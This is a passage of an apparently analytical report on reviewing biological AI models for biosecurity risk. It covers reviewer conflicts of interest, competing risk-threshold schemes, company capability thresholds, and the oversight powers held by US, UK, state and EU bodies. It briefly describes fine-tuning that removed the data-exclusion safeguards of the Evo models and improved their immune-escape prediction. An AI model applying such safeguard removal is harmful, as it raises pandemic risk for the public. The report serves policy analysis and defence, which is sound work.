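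The pattern extends beyond medicine to nutrition research. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, discusses an analysis of 206 publications on the health effects of milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable result were four to eight times higher when the drink's manufacturer had paid for the study. None of the 16 intervention studies funded solely by industry reported an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the 19 with mixed or no industry funding.

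An important weakness of all these comparisons is that nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random, so part of the difference could arise because companies pay for trials of products they already expect to work. Lundh and colleagues also found 19 papers on the size of the treatment effect that they could not combine, because the papers reported their data differently and had inconsistent results.

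Applying the numbers to biological models requires further assumptions. The main Cochrane figure concerns whether a product works, while a biosecurity review looks for harm. The bias could be smaller for biological models, because drug companies earn money from sales, while most biological models come from universities and many developers give away at least part of their work. It could also be larger, because drug trials have protocols, statistical plans and regulators to restrain their sponsors, and self-reviews have none of these. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* notes that less is known about the effects of industry funding on basic science, which is closer to the work of a protein-design laboratory. The medical evidence is a good reason to expect ties to bias reviews in the developer's favour, but it is not enough to estimate the size of the bias.

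### Enthusiasm and the choice of reviewers

In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) asked 18 experienced reviewers of dual-use research and 49 students to assess up to four past projects from iGEM, an international student competition in synthetic biology. None of the projects was an AI model. The participants rated how risky each project was, how excited they felt about it, and how familiar they were with its topic and methods.

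Greene and colleagues expected excited or knowledgeable reviewers to see less risk, but found no significant correlation. This is mild evidence against the idea that people see less risk in science they admire. The study did not test conflicts of interest, because the participants rated anonymised projects from past competitions and had nothing obvious to gain from a low score. The sample was also small, with 8 to 11 experts rating each project.

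The experts disagreed widely, however, which gives a developer another way to get a favourable review. Their ratings for some projects covered four of the scale's five points. A developer who knows the field can probably guess which experts worry less about risk and ask them. The review could then favour release even if every reviewer gave an honest opinion, without payment or pressure.

A unanimous panel is also weaker evidence than it looks. When eight experts considered the options for a project on using insects to carry bacteria-killing viruses to crops, two wanted to stop it. Greene and colleagues calculate that if a quarter of all experts wanted to stop the project, a randomly chosen panel of five would have a 24% chance of containing no objector. For a panel of three, the size of PST's, the same calculation gives 42%. A developer who picks the panel could easily raise that chance,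 even unintentionally.

### The case for reviewers with ties

Developers can reasonably argue that they know their models best, which is a good reason to involve them in a review but doesn't show that they should make the final judgement. Hanke and colleagues note that many biological models are built for a specific purpose that the developer knows from the start. *The time window before biological AI spreads* argues that outsiders cannot easily evaluate capabilities that come from proprietary or otherwise inaccessible data. A developer can explain the training data to an outside reviewer without also deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

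The shortage of qualified people is a harder problem. A good review needs knowledge of AI, biosecurity and national security, a combination that Hanke and colleagues call "very scarce" and hard to scale across review bodies. Relevant intelligence is also often classified. The same few people therefore appear in many places. Jaspreet Pannu, for example, is a co-author of Evo 2 and the lead author of one of the lists of capabilities of concern that Hanke and colleagues suggest reviewers use. Pannu is also one of those colleagues. This overlap is not improper, and a rule barring anyone with a tie to a major developer would exclude some of the people who have thought hardest about the subject.

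Insiders can also change a model while it is still easy to do so. Arc Institute trained Evo 2 for several months on more than 2,000 specialised processors, so a late request to exclude more viruses from the training data would have meant repeating much of that work. A colleague present at the planning stage could have made the same request before training began.

Evo 2 is consistent with the argument for insiders without confirming it. Its team included people with biosecurity expertise and excluded human viruses before training, which is what one would hope to see if early expert involvement worked. But the original Evo had the same exclusion, and there is no public account of who proposed it for either model.

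There is also evidence that people who share credit for a model can publish findings unfavorable to it. Later in 2025, two of Evo 2's authors, Pannu and Tina Hernandez-Boussard, joined Black, Hanke and others in writing *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, a study of how well this kind of safeguard withstands deliberate fine-tuning. Hanke and colleagues cite it as evidence that users can undo such safeguards.

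There are two reasons not to make too much of this. Evo 2's weights were already public, so the study came too late to affect the release. Biosecurity researchers are also expected to find flaws in safeguards, and they gain attention and funding when people take the risk seriously. These professional interests may push them towards a harsher verdict, which would counter any leniency from co-authorship.

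The earlier article by Bloomfield and colleagues, published in August 2024, drew attention to the fine-tuning that had bypassed the original Evo's data exclusion. Three of its ten authors, Pannu, Hernandez-Boussard and Madelena Ng, also appear in the Evo 2 author list in Stanford's *All Publications*. Six months later, Arc released Evo 2 with the same kind of exclusion and with open weights. The three may well have thought this acceptable, since they had also written that they did not expect current biological models to pose substantial risk. They may equally have objected or had no say, and outsiders cannot tell which.

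### What a conflict-of-interest statement should contain

The field is too small to exclude reviewers with ties to developers, so readers need to know what those ties are. Standard conflict-of-interest wording is too narrow to reveal them all. *Cyberbiosecurity*, an article on protecting the biological economy, declares that its authors had no "commercial or financial relationships that could be construed as a potential conflict of interest". A model's co-author could truthfully sign the same statement, as could a reviewer hoping for early access to the next version.

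Bloomfield and colleagues disclosed their ties better, and did so briefly. Where their article discusses Evo, it gives the initials of the three of them who had also co-written the Evo paper. It also gives the initials of the two who had signed the protein design commitments as supporters. Readers would want to know about both relationships, even if neither involved money.

A useful statement for a biosecurity review would cover:

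- each reviewer's name or, if there is a security reason to withhold it, their field and type of employer;
- any employment, co-authorship, payment or shared grant linking the reviewer to the developer in, say, the past five years, including who paid and whether the payment depended on the result;
- anything the reviewer expects to need from the developer later, such as data or access to a model;
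- who chose the reviewers, how many people the developer approached, and whether the paper leaves out anyone's opinion;
- what each reviewer worked on, what they saw, and whether they reported before the decision to release;
- whether the developer could edit the reviewer's conclusions or prevent their publication.

The number of people approached matters because experts disagree so much. Three favourable opinions out of three are more reassuring than three out of nine. Details of timing and editing rights let readers work out which steps a tie could have affected.

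A short disclosure statement can show readers where to look for bias, though it does not remove it. Suppose the university group with the virus model reported using two reviewers. One was a co-author who helped choose the tests. The other was an unpaid virologist from another university who had never worked with the group and first saw the results a week before release. Readers would then know that no independent reviewer had influenced the choice of tests, and that the virologist's approval applied only to the results the group had decided to collect.

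## Why there is no shared threshold for unacceptable risk

Even an independent reviewer would have to decide how much risk is too much, and the field has no agreed answer. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) observe in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field, that AI developers and policymakers have not clearly and consistently defined the most dangerous model capabilities.

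A usable risk threshold has three components: a defined capability, a test that measures it, and a score that triggers a named action. The university group whose model predicts how well variants of a virus will infect human cells could write one before running any tests. It might promise to offer the model only through managed access if the model's ranking of unfamiliar variants correlates with laboratory measurements at 0.6 (an invented figure) or higher, where 0 is guesswork and 1 is a perfect ranking. If the group left out the capability, nobody would know what the test was for. Without the test, two reviewers could disagree about whether the same model had crossed the threshold, and without the score and the action, the group could call any result acceptable.

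### What the existing schemes supply

*Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on the first component. It takes the kinds of experiment that a 2024 US policy on dual-use research singled out for risk assessment and gives examples of AI model capabilities that would correspond to each.

Pannu and colleagues' list has two categories. Category 1 contains nine research outcomes, such as making a pathogen more virulent, making a toxin more toxic, changing which species a pathogen can infect, or helping it escape diagnostic tests. Category 2 contains four outcomes involving pathogens that could cause a pandemic. Three are greater transmissibility, virulence and immune evasion in humans, and the fourth is creating or obtaining such a pathogen. Pannu and colleagues want developers and governments to test for Category 2 first,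 because a transmissible pathogen can keep spreading while the harm from a toxin is self-limiting. When they wrote, scientists had fully achieved and validated only one of the AI capabilities on the list, designing viral variants that evade immunity.

Pannu and colleagues deliberately name no pathogens in their list. Lists of named pathogens are easy to follow, but they argue that such lists adapt poorly to new technology and can give a false sense of security. Leaving out the names makes the list vague. They describe its entries as generic and say that someone still has to turn them into standardised tests with thresholds.

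The Global Risk Index, which Webster and colleagues published in 2025 for RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, comes closer to supplying a score. According to Zakaria (2026), in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, the team gathered 1,131 tools in eight categories, including protein engineering, viral vector design and pathogen property prediction. (Chan and colleagues put the total at 1,107.) The team shortlisted 367 that might be at the frontier of the field, then picked 57 of those that covered a range of tasks and designs. It scored each one on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability, and combined the results into a composite score.

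Thirteen of the 57 tools (23%) fell in the top band, which RAND labels Red and for which the index recommends action. Another 15 were Amber, which warrants case-by-case follow-up, and the other 29 needed no immediate action. The team looked for advanced tools and chose them for variety, so the 23% does not describe biological models in general.

Zakaria calls only for urgent, deeper assessment of priority tools, using evaluations and red-teaming. A Red rating is therefore a reason to test a tool rather than a test result. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, a paper from a weekend hackathon, that the index does not name the tools it scored. This means developers cannot check whether their own model resembles a Red one.

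A third scheme classifies training data instead of models. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels. The name resembles that of laboratory biosafety levels, but the levels in the two systems do not correspond.

- Level 0 is the vast majority of biological data, which would remain unrestricted.
- Level 1 is data that could teach a model the general patterns of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as their genome sequences and protein structures.
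- Level 2 is data on properties such as host range and environmental stability, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals.
- Level 3 is data on transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment, for families likely to infect humans.
- Level 4 is data on variants that are more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural strains, for families likely to cause human pandemics.

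Much of the data in Levels 2 to 4 is functional, meaning it records what a virus or viral protein does, such as how tightly it binds to a human receptor. Controls would tighten as the level rises. For especially sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues propose trusted research environments. These are secure computer systems where approved scientists run their own code and can take out only results that have been checked. Scientists who trained a model there on highly hazardous data could not take out its raw weights.

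| Scheme | What it classifies | Capability | Test | Score and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities of concern | Models | Defined in general terms | None | None |
| Global Risk Index | Existing tools | Scored as part of the rating | None; the rating helps decide which tools to test | Three bands, the highest of which leads to deeper assessment |
| Biosecurity Data Levels | Training data | Implied by what the data could teach a model | None | No score; the type of data determines the access controls |

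### One virus model under all three schemes

Suppose the university group trained its model on public viral genomes and on its own new measurements of how well thousands of variants of a viral surface protein let the virus infect human cells. The virus belongs to a family that infects people. The group wants to release the model's weights.

Under Pannu and colleagues' scheme, the model probably has a capability of concern, because its predictions bear on transmissibility and host range. It would be a Category 2 priority if the virus could cause a pandemic. A reviewer could disagree, because most of the listed capabilities involve designing something and this model only ranks variants that a user proposes. Chan and colleagues treat predicting a property, optimising an existing sequence and constructing a viable organism as distinct technical achievements, so the reviewer would have to decide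 whether prediction is enough. If it is, the group should evaluate the model, but the list doesn't specify what result would be too dangerous.

The Global Risk Index would probably class the model under pathogen property prediction. The model's capability score could be high, because some of the Red tools predict mutations that may help pandemic pathogens evade immunity. But the composite score also depends on availability, so publishing the weights would presumably raise it and keeping the model on a private server would lower it. This makes sense for ranking tools already in circulation, but it is awkward for a group deciding whether to release its model, because the score depends partly on that decision.

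The group could get around this by scoring the model once for each release plan. RAND is developing an online calculator that might make this easy. Developers would enter the model's characteristics and their deployment choices and receive a self-assessment of risk with suggestions for voluntary safeguards. RAND says the result will not serve as a safety certificate.

The Biosecurity Data Levels would apply to the group's measurements but would not rate the model itself. The measurements probably belong in Level 3, since a model could learn from them about the transmissibility of viruses from a family that infects humans. The public genomes are Level 1 data, but they would stay public because Bloomfield and colleagues mainly want to control new data before it becomes generally available.

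All three schemes would flag this model rather than one that designs enzymes for washing powder, but they can disagree when the details change. If the group found a better training method and reached the same accuracy from the genomes alone, its most sensitive data would drop from Level 3 to Level 1, although the model would be just as useful to an attacker. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They assume that functional data contributes most to dangerous capabilities, but several existing models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and they accept that the levels would need revision if sequence data turned out to be enough. Conversely, a model trained on Level 3 data might be too inaccurate to help anyone.

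If the group instead kept the weights private, its index score would fall while its capabilities and data levels stayed the same. No scheme specifies whether a measured correlation of 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8 should stop the release.

### Why a standard test is hard to write

Biological models produce different kinds of output. EVEScape ranks mutations, ProteinMPNN proposes sequences and PST produces embeddings. Pannu and colleagues therefore expect tests to vary by model type and architecture. Evo 2's developers adapted ProteinGym, an existing benchmark of how well models predict the effects of mutations on proteins.

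ProteinGym suits a model that scores mutations, but it would be a poor test of one that generates whole protein structures. A common standard would therefore need several tests, each with its own cut-off. Someone would also have to show that the cut-offs represented similar levels of risk, for example that a correlation of 0.6 for a model that ranks variants is about as worrying as a 5% success rate for a model that designs them.

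Computed scores also do not reliably predict laboratory results. Most of the Evo 2 phage designs that Arc's scientists tested did not work. Even a working design is far from being a dangerous pathogen, which Chan and colleagues say would probably need further traits, such as efficient replication in a suitable host, transmissibility and virulence. A model could do well on a test of one trait without being able to combine that trait with the others.

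The fine-tuning study of Evo 2 shows how this leaves room for different readings. After the scientists further trained the model on 110 viruses that infect humans, its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a sequence, fell for human viruses it had not been trained on. Bloomfield and colleagues report that it also became better at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. Chan and colleagues describe the resulting ability as modest. Both descriptions can be accurate, but nobody had set a threshold for deciding whether a modest ability of this kind is acceptable in a freely downloadable model.

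The most direct test would often be too dangerous to run. To check whether a variant is as infectious as the model predicts, someone would have to make it, and an accident could cause the harm that the review was supposed to prevent. The US government has asked for "peaceful proxy" evaluations, which would measure a worrying capability through safer experiments. The university group might, for instance, test its model's predictions on a harmless relative of the virus. But the model could be better or worse at predicting the dangerous virus, and checking this directly would mean doing the experiment that the proxy was designed to avoid. Measurements from past research can provide some of the missing evidence, provided the model did not train on them.

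A more sceptical view is that the field isn't ready to set cut-offs. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) reviewed the published research on language models and biological tools and found it often speculative or methodologically immature. They concluded that the models of the time posed no immediate risk. They recommend studying the whole chain of events that leads to an attack, including access to materials, specialist skills and laboratories, and not only what a model can do. They also warn against mandating assessments that lack a sound theory or rigorous methods.

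This is a good argument against banning a model because of its score on an unproven test. It is weaker against a threshold that only triggers more testing, since that testing would help produce the evidence Peppin and colleagues find missing.

### How far experts disagree

Without a reliable test, a threshold depends on expert ratings, and in Greene and colleagues' study the experts' ratings of some student projects covered four of the scale's five points. A pass mark on that scale can go in any of four places, between one point and the next. For those projects, at least three of the four would have split the experts, so moving the pass mark would mostly have changed which experts were in the minority.

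There is less evidence about how experts would rate an AI model. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites research based on 130 expert interviews, in which roughly 76% of the experts expressed concern about the misuse of AI in biology. However, an expert can be concerned about misuse in general without supporting a particular cut-off.

Part of the disagreement is about facts, especially how far a lack of hands-on laboratory skill will hold attackers back. In a randomised study of 153 novices described by Chan and colleagues, access to language models from mid-2025 did not significantly help participants complete laboratory tasks related to making a virus. According to a later analysis, such studies overstate the barrier. The dispute also matters for biological models, because a reviewer who thinks laboratory skill will remain scarce can accept a more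 capable design tool. Better experiments could narrow this disagreement, but they could not settle how large a benefit to medicine would justify a small chance of a pandemic.

Asking experts for ranges instead of single ratings helps distinguish disagreement from uncertainty. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* compares its author's estimates of annual deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers with those of six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record. The reviewers gave low, middle and high estimates. Two reviewers whose wide ranges overlap are mostly uncertain, while two with narrow ranges far apart disagree.

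### Thresholds at language model companies

Many companies that build large language models have published thresholds. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found capability thresholds in nine of twelve published company safety policies. Anterola and colleagues, who cite this count, compared the biological thresholds of three companies.

| Company | Lower threshold | Upper threshold | Companies' own verdicts up to April 2026 |
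|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds in making and using weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | Significant help for expert-backed teams, with potential damage far beyond that of COVID-19 | Lower threshold treated as crossed since Claude Opus 4, as a precaution; upper threshold not crossed |
| Google DeepMind | Enough help for actors with low to medium resources to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | None published | Gemini 3 Pro below the threshold |
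| OpenAI | Meaningful help for novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 | Help for an expert in developing a highly dangerous new threat, or completion of the whole process without human intervention | GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 treated as having crossed the lower threshold, as a precaution; upper threshold not crossed |

The lower thresholds describe roughly the same danger, but as Anterola and colleagues point out, they agree only in their wording. That wording is hard to apply. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passes its lower threshold. It also said that many models already give the kind of "significant help" described in its upper threshold, if the text is read literally, and that it will probably revise the text. Its policy no longer specifies in advance which test results would show that a model has crossed either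 threshold.

Weak justification extends beyond these three companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one AI company's framework 2% for risk modelling. The framework sets a biological threshold but defines no method for modelling the risk.

Even a numerical threshold can leave it unclear whether a model has crossed it. In trials of how much Claude improved experts' laboratory protocols, Anthropic set a twofold improvement as its warning level. Claude Opus 4 reached 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 1.97. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. Anterola and colleagues note that the trials were small and that Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so the differences might be noise. With a margin of error of even a few per cent, Opus 4.5 could have been above or below the warning level.

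It can also be hard to tell from a high score how much risk a model poses. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the best language models score about 52%, compared with about 22% for human experts. Yet the measured effect of these models on the whole process of making and using a weapon remains small and uncertain.

Anterola and colleagues tried to put the companies' thresholds on a common scale by estimating the expected harm from misuse:

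Risk = N × P × H

Here N is the number of attempted attacks per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and H is the expected harm from a successful attack. To succeed, an attacker has to complete several stages, such as planning, obtaining materials, enhancing the pathogen and delivering it. P is therefore the product of the probabilities of completing each stage, given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones.

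As an invented example, suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of completing the planning, a 10% chance of producing a suitable design, and a 1% chance of making and delivering it. P is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000. A biological model that raised the chance of a suitable design to 40% would raise P to one in 500. The risk would be four times as high, although an attempt would still almost always fail. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many people try and how many could die.

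Attackers may also have a choice of routes. If there are two independent ways to complete a stage and each has a 10% chance of working, an attacker who tries both has a 19% chance of completing it (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), so an estimate based on one route would be too low.

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues were able to propose a complete threshold. It covers the ability to carry out a multi-step attack without human help, tested with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network and a fixed limit on how much text the model can process. A single full success would trigger stronger safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten, so both companies would have had to strengthen their safeguards. In practice, only OpenAI had a formal cyber threshold.

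They could not do the same for biology. Analysts can check estimates of cyber risk against records of real attacks, but sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare in modern times that N is effectively zero, nobody has observed P for the full chain, and H is hypothetical. Experts can estimate these values, but there are no outcomes to check their estimates against. Biology also has no counterpart to the simulated network, because no single test both covers the whole chain and is standardised across companies.

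University developers would gain little by copying the companies' thresholds. Language models mostly help with information and planning, while biological models help more with enhancing the pathogen. The companies' lower thresholds concern novices, not the trained scientists who could exploit a specialised model. The upper thresholds, which cover experts and novel threats, fit biological models better, but the companies agree least on these.

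### The case against one fixed threshold

A fixed threshold can become too lenient even if the model it governs never changes. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents, which are language models set up to carry out tasks using other software. The agents managed the first steps of operating biological tools, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. A developer that had set a high threshold because it assumed only trained scientists could run the model would then have to lower it.

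Comparisons with older tools go out of date in a different way. OpenAI compares its models with tools available in 2021, so models will tend to look more dangerous over time even if each adds little to the one before. PST's reviewers compared it with ESM-2, an existing model. If every developer did this and moved the baseline forward with each release, small, individually acceptable steps could add up to a large increase in capability that no review had considered as a whole.

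A single threshold could also catch models that are harmless or badly needed. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, uses the term "biological tool" for biological foundation models, specialised analytical software and parts of automated laboratory workflows. Its examples include a model that produced a new hypothesis about the behaviour of cancer cells. A cut-off based on general biological ability might restrict such a model without making anyone safer, and one based on computing power would measure a model's size instead of what it can do. A narrower cut-off based on the ability to predict immune escape would not restrict the cancer model, but it would still catch EVEScape, which is valuable to vaccine makers.

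Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on circumstances. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift their data restrictions for a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, because sharing data quickly could then save lives. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by a factor that depends on how the model is released. The factor is 1 for a public interface, lower for restricted access, and potentially above 1 for open weights, which users can copy and modify. Under this method, a test score that is acceptable for a model on a controlled server could be unacceptable for one that anyone can download.

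These are good reasons to have several thresholds and to revise them, but they don't justify having none. Pannu and colleagues want thresholds set in advance and want developers and policymakers to update them regularly. The two aims are compatible if thresholds are revised before the next model is tested. If the university group set its limit at 0.6, measured 0.63 and then decided that the limit should have been 0.7, the threshold would have had no effect. Publishing a dated version before testing would at least let readers see the change.

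The group could also set two cut-offs, a low one that triggers further tests and outside advice and a higher one that triggers managed access. If a harmless model crossed only the lower cut-off, the group would have some extra work to do but could still release the model openly.

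## Who has the power to overrule a developer

A published threshold has little force if only the developer can enforce it. The university group could promise managed access above a correlation of 0.6, measure 0.63 and put the weights online anyway. Probably only its university, funder or journal would have the authority to stop it.

An outside body may have the power to learn about a model, test it, publish a disagreement with its developer, or delay or stop its release. Having one of these powers does not guarantee having the others. For example, a security agency might test a model in secret and be unable to warn anyone, and a regulator that only receives reports cannot check whether they are true.

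Open weights let anyone test a model and criticise it, as the scientists who fine-tuned Evo 2 did. But publishing the weights also makes a model much harder to withdraw, because a withdrawal order would not reach the copies that people had already downloaded.

The table shows who had each power in December 2026 under rules and agreements made for AI models. It leaves out general legal powers, such as court orders.

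| Power | University genome model | Startup protein model | Frontier language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn about it | Nobody, until the developer publishes | Nobody, until the developer publishes | European Commission; US and UK testing institutes, by agreement; the public on release, under California law |
| Test it before release | Reviewers the developer invites | Reviewers the developer invites | US and UK testing institutes, by agreement; European Commission, which can demand access |
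| Publish a disagreement | Anyone, once the weights are public | Anyone with access, subject to the terms of use | Anyone with access, subject to the terms of use or a confidentiality agreement |
| Delay or stop release | Nobody | Nobody | European Commission, for the EU market |

### The 2023 and 2026 US orders

For almost 15 months, the United States had a reporting rule with a lower threshold for biological models. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models" (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to describe their training plans, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests. Until the department set its own criteria, the rule applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations (single arithmetic steps,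 such as a multiplication). For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

This gave the government a right to receive reports, but no right to test a model or stop its release. The reporting duty also had gaps. It applied to "companies", whereas a neighbouring clause on large computing clusters covered "companies, individuals, or other organizations or entities", which suggests that universities and non-profit institutes did not have to report their models. Until official guidance on red-teaming appeared, companies had to report only the biological weapons tests they had chosen to run, so a company that had run none would have had no results to send.

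President Donald Trump revoked the requirement on 20 January 2025, as PPC Land recounts in *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). Arc released Evo 2 the following month.

Trump's June 2026 order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to design a voluntary scheme. Under it, developers could give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order does not mention biology and rules out using the scheme to impose a mandatory licence or approval step.

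For biological models, the 2026 scheme has little in common with the 2023 requirement, although PPC Land describes it as closely mirroring the earlier one. The 2023 requirement was compulsory and set a lower threshold for biology. The 2026 scheme is optional and selects models by their hacking ability, so it would not pick out a model that predicted immune escape perfectly but could not hack.

The NSA's assessment is less voluntary than the rest of the 2026 system. Developers cannot opt out of it and may never learn the result (Breaking Defense, 2026). However, the order gives the agency no right to demand an unreleased model, so it may need the developer's cooperation to assess one before release.

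Extending the scheme to biology would require changes beyond adding a biological test. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a 30-day pause may be useful for software, but judging a biological model can take weeks or months. The article proposes two provisions that the June order lacks. The pause would end when specified work is complete, for example when DNA synthesis companies have updated their order-screening software, and a written statement issued at the start of the pause would identify who has the authority to end it.

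### Voluntary testing in the United States and the United Kingdom

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US body best placed to test biological models. NIST, the standards agency that houses the center, now calls it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* on its official page. According to a summary by SSTI, an organisation that follows innovation policy, Commerce says the center's remit covers unclassified evaluations of national security risks, including biosecurity. The center works through voluntary agreements with developers.

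In May 2026 CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Its earlier partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continue on updated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. This is far better access than PST's reviewers are known to have had. But NIST describes the results as driving "voluntary product improvements", so a company can release a model unchanged after a worrying result.

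All five partners are large AI companies. Google DeepMind also makes AlphaFold, but NIST's announcement is about frontier AI and doesn't mention any specialised biological model. A university could presumably ask CAISI for a test, but nothing requires the university to ask or CAISI to agree.

The United Kingdom has a similar arrangement. Its AI Security Institute, part of the government, tests frontier models with the developers' consent and publishes some of its findings. No British law requires a developer to submit a model for safety testing or wait for the institute's approval. The institute, like anyone else, can test a biological model once its weights are public, but that is too late to influence the decision to release them.

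Governments can also apply pressure without using formal powers. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a review of developments in AI and biology for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that the White House called on Anthropic not to release Claude Mythos Preview more widely. Anthropic had already withheld the model from general release because of its hacking abilities, so it is hard to judge how much difference the request made. Such pressure depends on officials knowing that a model exists. They follow a handful of AI companies closely, but are unlikely to notice a virus model from a university laboratory until the laboratory publishes a paper about it.

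### Bills in Congress and state laws

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. The US bill would require developers to give the NSA access to "covered foundation models" before first releasing or substantially changing them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to examine whether a model could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead.

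The bill would create a real power to delay a release, and that power would cover biological weapons. Whether it would cover specialised biological models depends on the definition of a covered model, which the Commerce Department would have to apply through regulations. The bill was still in committee in mid-November.

In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to write the testing institute, CAISI, into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Vedomosti, a Russian newspaper, reported in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) that in late November Republicans still hoped to pass a bill from the summer that would establish the center. The center would receive $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 to develop and test safety rules and monitor the industry.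 This funding might let it test more kinds of model, but these tasks do not include blocking a release.

The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of the next Congress. On 1 December it was still unclear what form AI legislation would take, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan support for mandatory safety frameworks for the most advanced models, but expects divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

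State laws do not fill the gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar.

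Most biological models meet none of the criteria in the California test. They are specialised and comparatively small, and their developers are mostly universities that earn no commercial revenue from them. Google's revenue is high enough, but the duties apply to a company's frontier models, so they do not cover AlphaFold merely because Google owns it. California does not approve releases in advance even for language models, though it requires disclosure and can impose fines.

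### The EU AI Act and ESM3

The European Union has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. It can demand information and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. If it finds a serious risk, it can tell the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model on the EU market or withdraw it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so it would often be acting after the release.

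The Commission can sometimes get access without using these powers. On 1 June 2026, two months before they took effect, it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, as PPC Land reports.

The powers cover only models that count as general-purpose. Article 55 of the Act sets the strictest duties, requiring providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to assess and reduce dangers such as help with biological weapons. A specialised model that does not count as general-purpose is therefore not covered, even if it is dangerous.

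Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, think the Article 55 duties should apply to ESM3 but conclude that they do not currently appear to. The developer, EvolutionaryScale, was a startup when it released the model. According to Teran, the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a research organisation, has since acquired the company.

The Act's text gives them some support. It defines a general-purpose model as one with "significant generality" that can competently perform many distinct tasks and fit into many other systems. ESM3 can generate proteins, predict their structures, find sequences that fit a given structure and annotate their functions. Under one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory passages that guide its interpretation, models count as general if they have at least a billion parameters and learned from large amounts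 of data by self-supervision. The smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion parameters. Another recital lists lower barriers to weapons development among the systemic risks, and an annex on designating models with systemic risk mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output.

There are also good arguments that ESM3 is not a general-purpose model. The Act does not specify whether tasks within a single field can be "distinct" enough, and a lawyer could describe everything ESM3 does as protein modelling. The recital that illustrates general-purpose models refers to text, audio, images and video. The Commission's 2025 guidelines are even less favourable to counting ESM3 as one. In them, the Commission suggests treating a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. The Commission focuses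 on language because people use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and it gives models of weather and other physical systems as examples outside the rules. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

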